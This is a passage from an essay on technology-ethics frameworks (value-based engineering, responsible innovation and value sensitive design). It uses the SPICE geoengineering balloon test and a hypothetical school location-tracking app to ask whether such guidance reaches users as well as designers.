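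Most of VBE works without Scheler's theory of values. A team can ask the three questions and trace requirements back to values even if its members believe that values are human inventions. Law also settles some conflicts for which a team might otherwise need the theory. If the fashion shop's customers rank helpfulness above privacy, the company still has to check that ranking against data protection law, which may require it to rank privacy higher. Winkler concludes that probably only practical use can show whether VSD's or VBE's idea of values leads to more ethical systems.

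### What an organisation needs

The price of the standard is hardly an obstacle, but putting it into practice is much more expensive. IEEE (2023) announced free access to its standards on AI ethics and governance, including IEEE 7000, although the joint ISO/IEC/IEEE edition costs $109 or more.

An organisation using VBE needs committed leaders, enough time and a Value Lead who understands ethics, management and technology, a combination that Spiekermann and Winkler admit is rare. It has to find stakeholder representatives and may have to pay them. It should also be able to inspect its main suppliers' systems, and be willing to drop suppliers that refuse and to abandon a profitable product on ethical grounds. The chief technology officer of Yoma, a UNICEF platform that tried VBE, estimated that VBE changed 80–85% of how one designs a system, though he said he would use it again.

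The telemedicine start-up's experience suggests that ISO/IEC/IEEE are optimistic in describing the standard as suitable for organisations of all sizes. The start-up had a budget for five people and relied on another company's video software, whose security it might not have been able to control.

Individuals can earn a certificate, which Austrian Standards' *Value-based engineering ambassador* describes as a qualification for people who know the methods and content of the standard. Candidates need at least 24 hours of relevant training or a year of relevant professional experience. They take an online multiple-choice test in English and pay €492 including tax, and the certificate lasts three years. It covers a person's knowledge, not any product, so a shopper who learns that a manufacturer employs a certified ambassador still doesn't know whether the company followed the process or listened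 to the ambassador.

*Building the ethical AI framework of the future* (2026) describes the IEEE 7000 series as "highly developer-centric" and lists it as voluntary. The standard contains no instructions for users, and by itself gives them no right to insist that a manufacturer follow it.

### What a user could ask

The three questions are much more portable than the five processes. A parent choosing a phone for a child could put them this way:

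- If every child in the class had this phone, who would be better off and who would be worse off?
- What habits has it encouraged in children we know who already have one?
- What would we refuse to give up for it, however convenient it was?

These questions pass the test of direct guidance because they are addressed to parents, concern a decision parents have to make, and need only some thought and perhaps a talk with other parents. The question about habits may even suit parents better than engineers, since an engineer has to imagine the effect on a child's character before the product exists, while a parent can lend the child a phone for a month and watch. The question about principles is also easier for a family, which only has to decide what it will accept at home.

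Harms are harder for a user to assess, because many depend on facts that only companies know. Spiekermann imagines Peter, the owner of an online shop, who discovers that his payment company is using his customers' purchase records for its own benefit. She advises organisations in his position to avoid partners they cannot inspect or control. Peter's customers have the same interest in those records, but they cannot inspect the payment company and may not know its name.

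Still, people can learn something from what a finished product does. *The Value of Gen-AI Conversations* (2025) used VBE to analyse conversations with a career-counselling chatbot and identify the values it undermined. The researchers had training and a systematic method, but a user who notices that a chatbot steers every conversation towards the same few careers is making a simpler observation of the same kind.

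Spiekermann's chapter on the ten principles comes close to addressing users. It is in plain language, and she asks readers whether they have been through an airport scanner and how it felt to raise their hands. But the principles that follow are for organisations and their leaders. She uses the reader's experience as a passenger to explain why engineers should think about dignity, and doesn't go on to discuss what a passenger might do.

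Its example of university admissions would have been easy to extend. A university tried an external AI service that scored applicants' letters for motivation and personality. The student leading the project knew almost nothing about how the scoring worked, but found out that the developers had trained the service on Twitter data. Spiekermann advises the university to ask applicants how they feel about such a system, and to drop the supplier if it won't explain how the service works. As far as she knows, the university abandoned the idea.

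Advice to applicants could start from the same concerns and suggest that they ask the admissions office whether software will score their letter, what its makers trained it on, and whether a person will also read the letter. Anyone can email those questions, but an applicant who gets a poor answer may still want the place.

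## Responsible innovation and the part it gives to the public

Responsible innovation can start earlier than value-based engineering, which starts once a company has a product idea. If it starts while a public funder is still deciding which research to pay for, members of the public could in principle influence whether anyone develops a technology at all. Test participants and stakeholder representatives usually have less influence than that.

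### Von Schomberg and the "right impacts"

René von Schomberg, an official at the European Commission, notes that a company must show that its product meets rules on safety, quality and efficacy before selling it, but nobody has a comparable duty to show that the product does any good. Governments leave that to the market, and justify their spending on research by the growth and jobs it should bring, whatever technologies result. Von Schomberg wants public research policy to aim at the "right impacts" instead.

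He uses the aims in the Treaty on European Union to decide which impacts are right. They include sustainable development, social justice, equality between women and men, and a high level of environmental protection. He argues that citizens don't have to agree on what makes a good life, because Europeans have already agreed on these aims democratically. The treaty is a sensible basis for a public funding programme, but it also calls for a highly competitive market economy and has no rule for choosing between aims that conflict.

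René von Schomberg's widely cited 2011 definition describes responsible innovation as a transparent process in which innovators and "societal actors" become "mutually responsive to each other". Together they consider whether an innovation and its products are ethically acceptable, sustainable and desirable for society.

Von Schomberg is less keen on asking citizens to vote on research. His example is YouCut, a website where the American politician Eric Cantor invited people to choose federal programmes to cut. Cantor had complained about public money for video game technology, yet surgeons later adapted Microsoft's Kinect game controller for keyhole operations. Von Schomberg doubts that people would have voted against such research if they had known about this use. But Microsoft hadn't foreseen it either, so the example counts against expert forecasts as much as public votes.

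### The four dimensions

Stilgoe, Owen and Macnaghten's version is easier to apply to a particular project. They want researchers to discuss the risks of their work, but also why they are doing it, who will benefit and what the alternatives are. Their four dimensions divide the task roughly as follows.

| Dimension | Typical questions | Techniques | Who must act on the answers |
|---|---|---|---|
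| Anticipation | What else might this do? What don't we know? | Scenarios, foresight studies, technology assessment | Researchers and funders, while plans can still change |
| Reflexivity | Why are we doing this? What are we taking for granted? | Codes of conduct, training, social scientists working in laboratories | Researchers and the institutions that govern them |
| Inclusion | Who is taking part? Who might see the matter differently? | Citizens' juries, focus groups, lay members on expert committees | Whoever commissions the discussion |
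| Responsiveness | What will we change because of what we have learned? | Stage gates, moratoriums, regulation, value sensitive design | Funders, regulators and project leaders |

The public appears mainly in the third row, and professionals or officials act on the answers in every row.

A Dutch plan to put smart electricity meters in every home shows what the dimensions could add. Van den Hoven (2017), in *Ethics for the Digital Age*, reports that the meters could record consumption every seven seconds. The readings would help electricity companies predict peaks in demand, but would also reveal a good deal about life inside the home, possibly even which film somebody had watched. Engineers who practised anticipation would have asked early what else the readings might show. If they had also practised reflexivity, they would have questioned whether a more efficient grid justified collecting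 such data. They could have included householders and privacy groups while the design was still open, and responded by collecting less.

Opposition grew for years until the upper house of the Dutch parliament rejected the smart meter plan on data protection grounds. The same house rejected a national system of electronic patient records after ten years of preparation and an estimated €300 million of investment. Van den Hoven concludes that the engineers should have taken privacy seriously from the start. That is good advice for engineers, but the smart meter case also shows that campaigners can stop a national project through parliament without waiting for its designers to consult them. Preparations for the patient records system had included consultation, but this was not enough to prevent its rejection.

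### The SPICE balloon test

The best-known trial of responsible innovation concerned SPICE (Stratospheric Particle Injection for Climate Engineering), a British project that investigated whether reflective particles sprayed high into the atmosphere could cool the planet. Most of the work took place in laboratories and on computers, but the team also wanted to test some equipment outdoors. They planned to pump water through a one-kilometre hose held up by a helium balloon, to see how the hose and balloon behaved in the wind. A working system would need a pipe 20 kilometres long.

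Geoengineering Monitor's *Geoengineering experiment cancelled amid patent row* (2012) puts the amount of water in the SPICE test at about 150 litres. Matthew Watson, who led SPICE, compared it to two bathtubs emptied over a field. Nobody seriously thought this could alter the climate, so an ordinary safety assessment would have given little reason to stop the test. The controversy was about what it might lead to.

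The project came out of a five-day workshop that two research councils held in 2010. Parkhill and Pidgeon (2011), in *Public Engagement on Geoengineering Research*, explain that peer reviewers recommended holding back the money for the balloon test. The Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC) did so and set up a stage gate, a review that a project must pass before its next stage can go ahead. An independent panel would assess the team against five criteria and advise the council. As Stilgoe and colleagues describe them, the team had to:

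1. show that the test was safe and that it had identified and managed the main risks;
2. comply with the relevant regulations;
3. explain the nature and purpose of the project clearly to everyone concerned;
4. describe possible future uses and their effects, and arrange to review them as new information emerged;
5. find ways to understand what the public and interested organisations thought of those uses and effects.

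Researchers from a separate project ran a public dialogue for the fifth criterion. *Deliberating Stratospheric Aerosols for Climate Geoengineering and the SPICE Project* (Pidgeon, Parkhill and colleagues, 2013) reports that 32 people took part in Cardiff, Norwich and Nottingham. Recruiters approached them in public places and invited them to discuss "societal responses to climate change", without mentioning geoengineering, the deliberate, large-scale alteration of the climate. Each group met for a day and a half. On the first day they discussed climate change and four kinds of geoengineering, and for homework they told a friend or relative what they had learned. On the second day they heard about the balloon test, wrote their own questions and put them to an engineer from the SPICE team.

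Some participants wanted to know whether the gas in the balloon could catch fire, as the Hindenburg airship had in 1937. Others questioned the order of the research. One thought it might waste money to test a way of delivering the particles before anyone knew whether the particles would work. Participants also asked who would control such a technology internationally. Almost all were willing to let the test proceed if it was safe and the team was open about it, but very few were comfortable with the idea of putting particles in the stratosphere. Pidgeon and colleagues warn against reading their "reluctant acceptance" of the test as support for geoengineering.

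The panel met in June 2011 and judged that the dialogue had met the requirement for public engagement, although the team had not yet met all the other criteria. It asked the team to draw on participants' concerns when planning how to communicate with people near the test site, to keep the wider risks and ethics under review, and to consult interested organisations. The 32 participants therefore influenced what the team had to do next. They could choose their questions and attach conditions to their approval, but those conditions were not binding. They could not release or withhold the money, or redirect it to another kind of climate research. Parkhill and Pidgeon had described the dialogue from the outset as "one piece of evidence" for the panel.

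At the British Science Festival in September 2011, the team announced when and where the test would take place. Scientific American's *U.K. Geoengineering Tests Delayed until Spring* describes a petition against it from 60 organisations, which the Canadian environmental organisation ETC Group promoted. Opponents argued that the test would distract from cutting emissions and send the wrong signal to other countries. The research council then postponed it. Nature's *SPICE put on ice* (2011) reports that ETC claimed its letter had halted the project, while Watson credited the advisory panel. The panel worried that his team had done too little to engage with environmental groups before the announcement. On either account, organised objectors were at the centre of the dispute, and the dialogue had not been designed to gather their views.

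Phil Macnaghten, who chaired the panel, and Richard Owen, who designed the governance process, published their own criticisms that November. The Reluctant Geoengineer (2011), a blog by the leader of SPICE, quotes their view that the framework should have been in place before anyone conceived the project, and that the team should not have announced a date until it had met the criteria. Macnaghten and Owen also wrote the four dimensions with a third colleague, so much of what people know about this case comes from those who ran it, although they were willing to say what went wrong.

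The team called off the test in May 2012, and accounts of the reasons vary. Pidgeon and colleagues mainly blame difficulties over a patent application for the pipe technology. Watson cited the lack of rules for such experiments as one factor. Physics World's *Geoengineering balloon trial cancelled* reports that, in another statement, the team said EPSRC had not given the go-ahead. These explanations are compatible, and none of them is that the public rejected the test. Participants in the dialogue had said little about patents, but several had expressed distrust of commercial involvement without being prompted and wanted society to oversee it. They had noticed the right problem but had no way to make anyone deal with it before it became a crisis.

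### How funders spread the idea, and what Europe did with it

Research funders were well placed to promote responsible innovation because they could write it into their programmes. EPSRC adopted the four-dimensional framework as policy in 2014. The Dutch Research Council had run a programme on responsible innovation since 2008, and the Research Council of Norway later funded responsible innovation as part of its Digital Life programme. These policies alone don't show that researchers changed how they worked.

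The European Commission put the most effort into turning the idea into policy, and changed it considerably in the process. Owen, von Schomberg and Macnaghten (2021), in *An unfinished journey?*, trace the background to 2001, when the Commission was worried about public distrust after mad cow disease and the dispute over genetically modified food. It wanted citizens to have more say in policy, including science policy. In May 2011 it invited academics and officials to a workshop on "responsible research and innovation". Few of them had heard the term, and a director asked them to help define it.

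By 2014 the Commission was presenting the idea under six headings, or "keys": public engagement, gender equality, science education, open access to research, ethics and governance. This puzzled academics, since earlier versions had said very little about science education and nothing about gender. According to Owen and colleagues, the keys matched existing lines of work in the Commission's science and society programme, so using them gave the programme and its staff continuity. Governance later dropped out because it seemed too hard to implement. The Commission had also considered options ranging from no change to a legally binding initiative, and chose one known as "improved business as usual".

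The keys are worthy aims, but they can replace the harder questions. A research team could make its papers free to read, recruit equal numbers of men and women and give talks in schools without asking anyone outside the team whether the research was a good idea.

Responsible innovation was a theme throughout Horizon 2020, the EU research programme that ended in 2020, but it lost that position under the next programme, Horizon Europe. SwissCore's *RRI in Horizon Europe*, an analysis written before the new programme began, found that the combined concept had dissolved and that the EU would promote its components, known as keys, separately. A project can therefore receive support for open access or public engagement without the larger idea that once connected them. Horizon Europe runs until 2027, so it still sets the terms for EU research funding in 2026. Academics have continued to teach and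 develop responsible innovation, including in work published in 2025.

### Consultation on somebody else's agenda

Critics of public engagement often complain that organisers invite people to discuss an agenda others have already set. The complaint fits SPICE fairly well. The research councils had decided to fund work on geoengineering, and the team had proposed a balloon and a hose, before any of the 32 participants heard about it. Pidgeon and colleagues concede that people with little experience of an issue may simply reproduce a sponsor's view when they discuss it in the sponsor's terms, and that seeking out people without strong opinions excludes the most committed supporters and opponents.

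They tried to limit the problem by presenting geoengineering as one possible response to climate change, alongside cutting emissions and adapting to the effects. They also avoided calling it natural or an emergency measure, and gave participants room to question whether the research was necessary at all. These precautions probably made the discussion fairer, but its subject was still SPICE. Participants could say they would rather have spent the money on reducing emissions, but the panel's decision would still be about the project's balloon.

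Proponents reply that inclusion is only one of the four dimensions. For Stilgoe and colleagues, responsiveness means being able to change a project's direction when people's values or the circumstances require it. By that standard, organisers who hold a consultation that cannot change anything have failed to practise responsible innovation. This is a fair reading of the framework, and it had a practical effect in SPICE, where the council withheld money from a test that posed almost no physical danger.

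But the council could do that only because it controlled the budget. A company developing a product with its own money faces no such gate unless a regulator or investor creates one. It also knows more about the product than its critics do and has more to lose from delay, so mutual responsiveness would require it to give up an advantage voluntarily. The reply explains what innovators should do after listening to the public, but gives the public no way to make them do it.

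In *Identifying interventions for responsible innovation*, Pesch (2022) would rather ask under what conditions a new technology could become acceptable than whether it is acceptable, a yes-or-no question he thinks is unproductive. The SPICE participants approached the balloon in this way, which suits people who can still change a design. Pesch accordingly describes responsible innovation as a source of guidance for researchers and technology developers. Users of a finished product mostly face the yes-or-no choice that Winner described.

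### Robots and sensors for older people

*Addressing Value Tensions in the Design of Technologies to Support Older Persons* (Felber, Lipworth and colleagues, 2025) combines responsible innovation with VSD for devices such as fall alarms, sensors and care robots. It draws on a Swiss project's 60 interviews with people aged 65 or over, professional carers, and relatives who provide care.

The interviewees disagreed about what good care involves. One professional carer wondered why nurses should spend so much time measuring blood pressure and weight when a machine could do it. An older person living at home feared losing those visits, which were among "the few contacts you still have with a human being". Older people also disagreed with one another. One pointed out that a robot would not notice a bit of sand in somebody's eye, while another would rather have a friendly robot than an unpleasant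 carer who was only there for the money.

Felber and colleagues use responsible innovation mainly to bring such views into the design process and to make designers examine their own values, so that these don't quietly take precedence. They find it less helpful when values conflict. Its proponents recommend dialogue, but earlier research suggests that economic values tend to take priority in such cases. VSD offers more specific suggestions. One is to look for a course of action that people can support for different reasons. For example, a care provider could automate the measurements but commit to using the time saved for other personal care, such as exercising with the older person.

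They then imagine a company that wants to build a nursing home robot to talk with residents and guide them through exercises. The company first asks residents and carers what matters to them, and consults designers and ethicists about how the robot might affect those values. It then builds a prototype, has residents and carers test it, and revises it, repeating this as often as necessary. Even so, some disagreements are likely to remain. If the designers make the robot less cheerful, people who found it childish may be satisfied, but others may find it rude. Both groups care about dignity, and there is no common scale for comparing their concerns.

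For such cases, Felber and colleagues borrow the idea of "voluntarist reasons" from the philosopher Ruth Chang. When the existing reasons don't settle a choice, people can create a reason by committing themselves to some consideration. The designers might commit themselves to whichever option is easiest to reverse, or to the one that distributes benefits and burdens most fairly. Because software is easier to change than hardware, they could offer several personalities and let residents choose one or reject them all. They should explain their reasoning and monitor the results.

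Favouring reversible choices makes sense when nobody knows how residents will react. But Felber and colleagues also allow designers to consider which option is easiest to develop, and a company could easily present a choice made for its own convenience as a matter of principle. They recommend giving precedence to older people's values, which would reduce that risk but not remove it, since the company would still interpret those values. The robot is also hypothetical. Felber and colleagues say researchers need to test their approach in practice, and that it may conflict with budgets and deadlines.

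They add that the two frameworks may be less useful for mature technologies, the kind most nursing homes buy. A designer also can't promise that carers will spend the time a robot saves them with residents, because the home's management sets the rota. Before a robot arrives, residents and relatives could ask the manager what staff will do with the extra time and what care residents who don't want the robot will receive.

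## What the three frameworks tell an app maker, a family and a parents' association

Suppose a secondary school proposes an app that shows parents where their children are. A small company has to decide what the app should do. The parents of a thirteen-year-old girl have to decide whether to install it on her phone. The parents' association has to decide at its next meeting whether to back the proposal.

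All three decisions involve the same values. The parents want their daughter to be safe, while she wants some privacy and their trust. A friend who walks home with her is an indirect stakeholder, because anyone who knows the girls are together can see where the friend is too.

The table shows each framework's advice on each decision. Advice counts as direct guidance if it meets all four conditions of the test (addressee, decision, steps or criteria, and means), and as partial if it meets only some.

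| Decision | Value sensitive design | Value-based engineering | Responsible innovation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company: what to build | Direct guidance: list the people affected and the harms and benefits to each, define the values at stake, and look for designs that ease the conflicts | Direct guidance, if the company has the staff: question stakeholders, rank the values and trace each requirement to a value | Direct guidance: ask what else the app might do, why anyone should build it and who is missing from the discussion, then adjust the plan |
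| Family: whether to install it | Partial: some usable steps, written for people designing a product | None: the company may consult the family | None: the company may consult the family |
| Parents' association: whether to back it | Partial: the same steps, and the idea of changing rules along with technology | None: the company may ask for representatives | Partial: broad criteria for judging an innovation together with its makers |

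### What the company can use

Friedman wrote a short guide to VSD for *Liberating Voices*, a collection of 136 "patterns" for people working towards social change. One of her eight suggestions is to treat a conflict between values as a constraint on the design rather than choosing one value over the other. The company could therefore look for something between a live map and no app. The app might tell parents only that their child has arrived at school, or show the child's location only after the child presses an alarm button.

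Friedman also recommends making the underlying technology flexible enough to change after release. If arrival alerts cause quarrels at home, the company could then let families switch them off without rebuilding the app.

Values can also conflict within one person, as Friedman and colleagues point out, and the balance between them can shift over time. A mother may want both to know where her daughter is and to have her learn to manage alone, and she may weigh these differently when the girl is sixteen. The company could respond with settings that reveal less as a child gets older. Friedman and colleagues also ask designers to be open about their own values and those their project supports. A company that sells to parents might have to admit that it puts parents' peace of mind first.

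For this company, the most useful question in value-based engineering is probably the one about character: what would years of tracking do to children's self-reliance and parents' trust? But a small company may be unable to follow the method, because it may have no Value Lead and no money to pay stakeholder representatives. The telemedicine start-up at least had help from Spiekermann and Winkler.

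Stilgoe and colleagues would want the company to ask why it is building the app and what the alternatives are. If parents are mainly worried about a dangerous road outside the school, a crossing patrol might protect children better than a map. These are good questions, but a company that sells apps has a financial reason not to pursue them very far.

### What the family and the association can use

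Friedman does include people outside the professions. In her guide, she lists "concerned direct and indirect stakeholders" among the people who might practise VSD, and points out that values are at stake when people adopt a technology as well as when others design it. The family could follow her first few suggestions by listing who would gain or lose from the app, and how.

The later suggestions are about designing technology, and Friedman says her advice on conflicts is "for the purposes of design". If the parents conclude that the app would reassure them but reduce their daughter's privacy, they can change only the settings the company has provided. The guide gives them no criteria for deciding whether to install the app. It therefore arguably meets the test's first condition but fails the second.

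The Joan Ganz Cooney Center's *The Family Tech Cycle* (2026) starts from the family's side. It describes how parents decide whether to bring a tool into the home, set it up and establish norms for its use, and then manage it until the next device comes along. The girl's parents would have to decide whether to install the app, whether they may look at it during an ordinary afternoon, and when to stop using it. VSD's steps for designers have no counterpart to this sequence.

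The association can borrow more. Friedman and colleagues advise designers to consider social arrangements together with technology, because some solutions appear only when both can change. The association cannot rewrite the app, but it could support it only on condition that teachers never see the map and that pupils whose families decline the app are treated like everyone else. *Methods*, a teaching text on technology policy, includes a simplified introduction to this method, along with stakeholder analysis and two other VSD methods. But the text is meant for students analysing a case, and an association that has to vote would still need to work out for itself what would justify a yes.

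Von Schomberg's definition of responsible innovation gives the association a role, as one of the "societal actors", and some criteria to discuss with the company. But the criterion of ethical acceptability will be of little help to parents who disagree about whether tracking is ethically acceptable. The association also cannot make the company respond, so it may lack the means to follow the advice.

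Value-based engineering gives the family and the parents' association no advice, though it could give them some influence. A sceptical parent who served as a stakeholder representative might persuade the company to drop the live map, but would still have to decide, without guidance, whether to install the app.

### A study of nine teenagers and their parents

This exercise can be checked against a real project. In *Parenting from the Pocket* (2010), Czeskis, Dermendjieva and colleagues, including Friedman, used VSD to study technologies for monitoring teenagers, such as mobile safety devices and systems that record their driving. They wanted to know what people should build, "if anything", so they did not assume that a monitoring device was a good idea.

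The team first wrote value scenarios and then interviewed 18 people, nine teenagers and their parents. A reader's notes on the study describe one scenario in which Ben catches his father, Paul, using a tracking app on Ben's phone, and another in which Naomi is afraid of strangers following her at night. According to the same notes, the interviewers asked when the device should always, sometimes or never share information, and had participants consider this both as users and as people the device affected indirectly.

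Czeskis and colleagues found significant differences along three lines:

- whether the information was about a teenager's inner state, such as mood, or external circumstances, such as location;
- whether there was an emergency;
- whether people received a notification.

They concluded that one of the main technical challenges was to protect information about teenagers strongly in ordinary situations but reveal it immediately in an emergency. For the invented school app, this counts against a map that parents can open whenever they like. The company would still have to define an emergency, which is awkward because a parent whose child is twenty minutes late may sincerely believe there is one. The reader's notes also mention teenagers in abusive households, who could be endangered if a parent learned their location.

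Czeskis and colleagues drew their evidence from families and directed their conclusions and technical recommendations at people who build such technologies. They also offered the study to researchers as an example of VSD in a complex security problem. This matches the first column of the table.

Yet the three distinctions would give the girl and her parents good questions to settle before they install anything: what the app will show, when her parents may look, and whether she will know that they have looked. These questions meet all four conditions of direct guidance. Nine families are far too few to show what most teenagers want, but that matters less here because each family would answer the questions for itself.

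Later work addressed the same readers. In *A Value Sensitive Design Approach to Adolescent Mobile Online Safety*, Ghosh (2018) hopes to help "researchers and designers" create better tools, which would in turn improve relationships between parents and teenagers.

### Eighteen approaches on two scales

Three frameworks and one invented app are a narrow basis for a general claim. *Ethics and Values in Design* (Donia and Shaw, 2021) reviewed 18 approaches to ethical design and 13 critiques, and rated them all on two scales.

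Normative strength is how definite an approach is about what is morally right. A strong approach names particular values or an ethical theory that designers should use to achieve a social goal. A moderate one prescribes a process for finding values, such as involving users, but leaves the goal open. A weak one may offer several values or methods without requiring any of them.

Designer agency is how much freedom an approach assumes designers have. On a high-agency view, design is mainly a technical task that designers lead while negotiating with others. On a moderate view, it is a political task in which different social groups influence its direction. On a low-agency view, culture and other large-scale forces heavily influence what designers do.

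Combining the two ratings for each approach gives this distribution:

| Normative strength | High agency | Moderate agency | Low agency | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 3, including VSD | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| Moderate | 4 | 2, including responsible design | 0 | 6 |
| Strong | 5 | 3, including VBE | 0 | 8 |
| Total | 12 | 6 | 0 | 18 |

Responsible design represents responsible innovation here. Grimpe, Hartswood and Jirotka proposed it in 2014 to bring the four dimensions of responsible innovation into the design of interactive technology, so the ratings for responsible design may not apply to the wider policy framework.

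The rating for VSD is also debatable. Donia and Shaw call it weak because it offers designers a list of values to consider without requiring particular ones. But Friedman says in her guide that VSD mainly concerns values such as human well-being, dignity and justice, and that these have moral standing whether or not a particular group accepts them. A society does not make slavery right by practising it. This is a firmer position than "weak" suggests, although it still gives the app company no guidance on how to rank safety and privacy.

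Suppose one of the company's designers wants the app to notify the girl whenever a parent checks her location, but a manager objects that parents are the customers and some would rather check unnoticed. According to Donia and Shaw, VSD assumes that designers can identify the relevant values and build them into a product. They rate VBE's assumptions about agency as moderate, partly because its proponents want company leaders to approve the priorities. Seeking that approval would at least involve the manager in the discussion.

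Of the critics, only Feng and Feenberg take a low-agency view, in which neither the designer nor the immediate design environment is the main influence on a product. Donia and Shaw understand why the other approaches avoid this view, because if designers have little freedom, it is hard to see who could act on advice to design more ethically. They suggest looking for ways to change the influences on designers, including managers' incentives and consumers' expectations about data. The parents' association could help change those expectations by telling the company that it would back only an app that notified children. The designer would then have a much better argument to take to the manager.

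The review is weaker evidence about guidance for users than its size suggests. It included only approaches that focused on the design process itself rather than on assessing a technology afterwards. A guide that helped parents judge a finished app would have been excluded, so the review cannot show that such guides are rare. Approaches also had to be concerned with ethics or values and have roughly five citations a year or other recognition from peers. This last requirement favours academic work over a leaflet from a parents' organisation. Donia and Shaw had no scale for how much freedom each approach assumes users have.

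Reflective design aims to do something for users directly. Sengers and colleagues want technology to make its users, as well as its designers, more aware of assumptions they normally leave unexamined. A tracking app designed this way might ask a parent who has checked the map ten times that day what they were worried about. Like VSD's cookie sidebar, the question would reach only people who already had the product.

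A narrow idea of practice also appears in writing on AI ethics. In *Reflections on Putting AI Ethics into Practice*, Bleher and Braun (2023) compared VSD with two other approaches: placing ethicists in engineering teams and giving developers tools based on ethical principles. In their analysis, "practice" in all three means some part of engineering, research or design. This does not include what a parent does with a finished app.

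### Sixty-three methods and their intended readers

A framework written for designers could still have produced some methods for other people. *Surveying a Landscape of Ethics-Focused Design Methods* (Chivukula, Li and colleagues, 2023) provides some evidence. The researchers began with VSD's methods and searched Google, Google Scholar and a computing library between January and November 2020. They found 89 candidates and cut these to 83 by excluding items such as software packages for detecting bias, codes of ethics and anything they could not clearly identify as a design method. They classified 63 of the 83 as methods with practical guidance, and the rest mainly as methodologies, theoretical commitments or broader conceptual frames.

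Two researchers coded nine of the methods to develop a list of characteristics, such as the intended audience, the materials needed and the expected result. The team then applied the list to all 63, discussing the codes until everyone agreed. They worked from published descriptions and did not study how people used the methods.

| Intended audience | Number of methods |
|---|---|
| Industry practitioners | 54 |
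| Academic researchers | 15 |
| Students | 6 |
| Educators | 3 |
| Anyone | 1 |

The numbers add up to more than 63 because some methods have several audiences. The descriptions of 13 methods didn't specify an audience, so the researchers inferred one. Within industry, 28 methods were for design professionals and 17 for technology professionals, but only one was for managers. This gap is important if Donia and Shaw are right that managers' expectations strongly influence what designers can do.

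Families and parents' associations do not appear as audiences in the survey by Chivukula and colleagues, partly because they define methods as structured supports for designers' everyday work. Their search terms included "ethical tools in design", and they left out participatory design, where people outside the profession have a larger part. The survey is therefore good evidence that designers have plenty of ethical methods written for them, but much weaker evidence about what exists for anyone else.

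Some of the 63 might still suit the parents' association. The researchers judged 35 to be for groups and another 23 to work for groups or individuals. Many are on websites or blogs, but 28 appeared in academic papers, which may be behind a paywall. In one of them, *Judgment Call the Game*, members of a design team play different stakeholders and write imaginary reviews of a product. The association's members could write reviews of the app as a pupil, a teacher or the friend on the walk home, and ask real pupils to correct them.

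The methods also tend to be used early in a product's life. Chivukula and colleagues matched 40 of them to the stage when designers explore a problem and its implications for the design, but only seven to the stage when designers launch and monitor the product, which is when most families first have to decide whether to use it.

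## Arguments for guiding designers rather than users

A shortage of ethical methods for families isn't necessarily a fault. Surgical textbooks are for surgeons, and patients benefit without reading them. A defender of the three frameworks could say much the same about design, and argue as follows:

1. The design of a technology influences what people do with it.
2. A technology is cheapest to change before it has spread.
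3. Designers make the important decisions at that stage.
4. Users know little about the technology and have few options.
5. Guidance about values should therefore go to designers.

Different authors supply different steps of the argument, and van den Hoven comes closest to giving all of it in *Designing in Ethics*. He complains that applied ethicists usually take the options as given and argue about which to choose. He would rather they helped to design better options, along with systems and institutions that "enable users to do what they ought to do". A typical applied ethicist might advise the parents of the thirteen-year-old on whether safety or privacy matters more. Van den Hoven's approach would favour an app that reports her arrival at school and nothing else, so that the family gives up little of either. Where such a design is possible, it is better than advice on choosing between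 two bad options.

### How far a design steers its users

The argument for guiding designers starts from the fact that designed objects, such as the bars on a city bench or the display on an office calendar, influence what people do. In *Materializing Morality*, Verbeek describes this influence as a script, meaning the actions that a device encourages or requires. For example, a tracking app that opens on a live map makes checking easy, while one that first asks parents to type a reason makes them pause. Verbeek calls the designer the "inscriber of scripts" and concludes that designers have a specific responsibility for them. Van de Poel (2024), in *Design for values*, more cautiously holds that building values into a technology makes them more likely, though not certain, to be realised when people use it.

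Ihde (2008), in *The Designer Fallacy and Technological Imagination*, argues that it is a mistake to think designers can determine how people will use a technology by shaping its material for an intended use. He calls this the "designer fallacy" and compares it to the idea, which most literary critics have given up, that an author's intention settles what a text means. Materials have limits and possibilities of their own, people find uses nobody planned, and the same device can take on different roles in different cultures. For example, engineers originally developed 3D printing to make industrial prototypes. *User ethics* (Brouwer and Galletly, 2025) recounts how hobbyists later used it to print teaching materials and art, and how in 2013 somebody used it to design and share a working gun.

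Scripts and unplanned uses both have a place in the theory of technological mediation, which Verbeek (2013), in *Technology design as experimental ethics*, traces to Ihde. On this view, technologies influence how people perceive the world and act in it, and people in turn influence what a technology becomes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Phenomenological Approaches to Ethics and Information Technology* gives the example of a mobile phone, which makes its owner seem reachable to other people. Likewise, when a girl has a tracking app on her phone, her parents come to expect that they can find her, and twenty minutes without a signal may start to look like an emergency. But families may differ over whether checking the map is spying or is more like glancing out of the window. The design has a large influence but still leaves the family something to decide, and advice could help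 them decide it.

Parvin and Pollock (2020) argue in *Unintended by Design* that people use the phrase "unintended consequences" to dismiss vital ethical and political concerns. A company whose app helped a violent parent find a child could truthfully say that it never intended that use, but it could easily have foreseen it.

### Collingridge's dilemma

Writers who claim that technology is easier to change early often cite David Collingridge's 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. Croy (1996), in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, sets out Collingridge's reasoning as a formal dilemma. People can easily change a technology early in its life, but they don't yet know what harm it will do, and by the time they know, control has become "costly and slow".

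Collingridge's example was the car. In 1908 it would have been easy to alter its design or the rules for its use, but nobody could have predicted air pollution or the trouble with leaded petrol. Today the harms are obvious, but so much else depends on the car that changing it means changing many other things. *Social Control of Technological Risks* adds that change is also politically harder by this time, because groups with an interest in keeping the technology going will resist it.

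Technology is hard to change late, which is a good reason to start early. Pozzi and Tacq (2024), in *From design intentions to critical practice*, note that under VSD, designers should specify the intended values at the earliest point of planning. Van den Hoven argues that the alternatives are poor, since laws often come too late and codes of conduct are often too weak. But if only designers receive guidance, it arrives when they know least about a technology's effects. A car designer who followed every step of VSD in 1908, for example, might have considered frightened horses but missed effects that emerged only later.

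Collingridge recommended making decisions whose mistakes people can discover quickly and correct at little expense. He didn't think better forecasts would solve the problem. Genus and Stirling say in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* that writers on responsible innovation often cite the dilemma but seldom engage with the rest of his thought. Collingridge distrusted experts, whom he considered too optimistic and too close to the large organisations that hired them. He wanted public scrutiny of a technology to continue for as long as debate was possible, and thought that learning by trial and error required interest groups "sharing power, each having a veto".

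Collingridge's work is therefore weak support for leaving values to designers. It also offers users little help because, as Genus and Stirling point out, he never explained how to decide who counts as affected or how to make sure those people have any influence.

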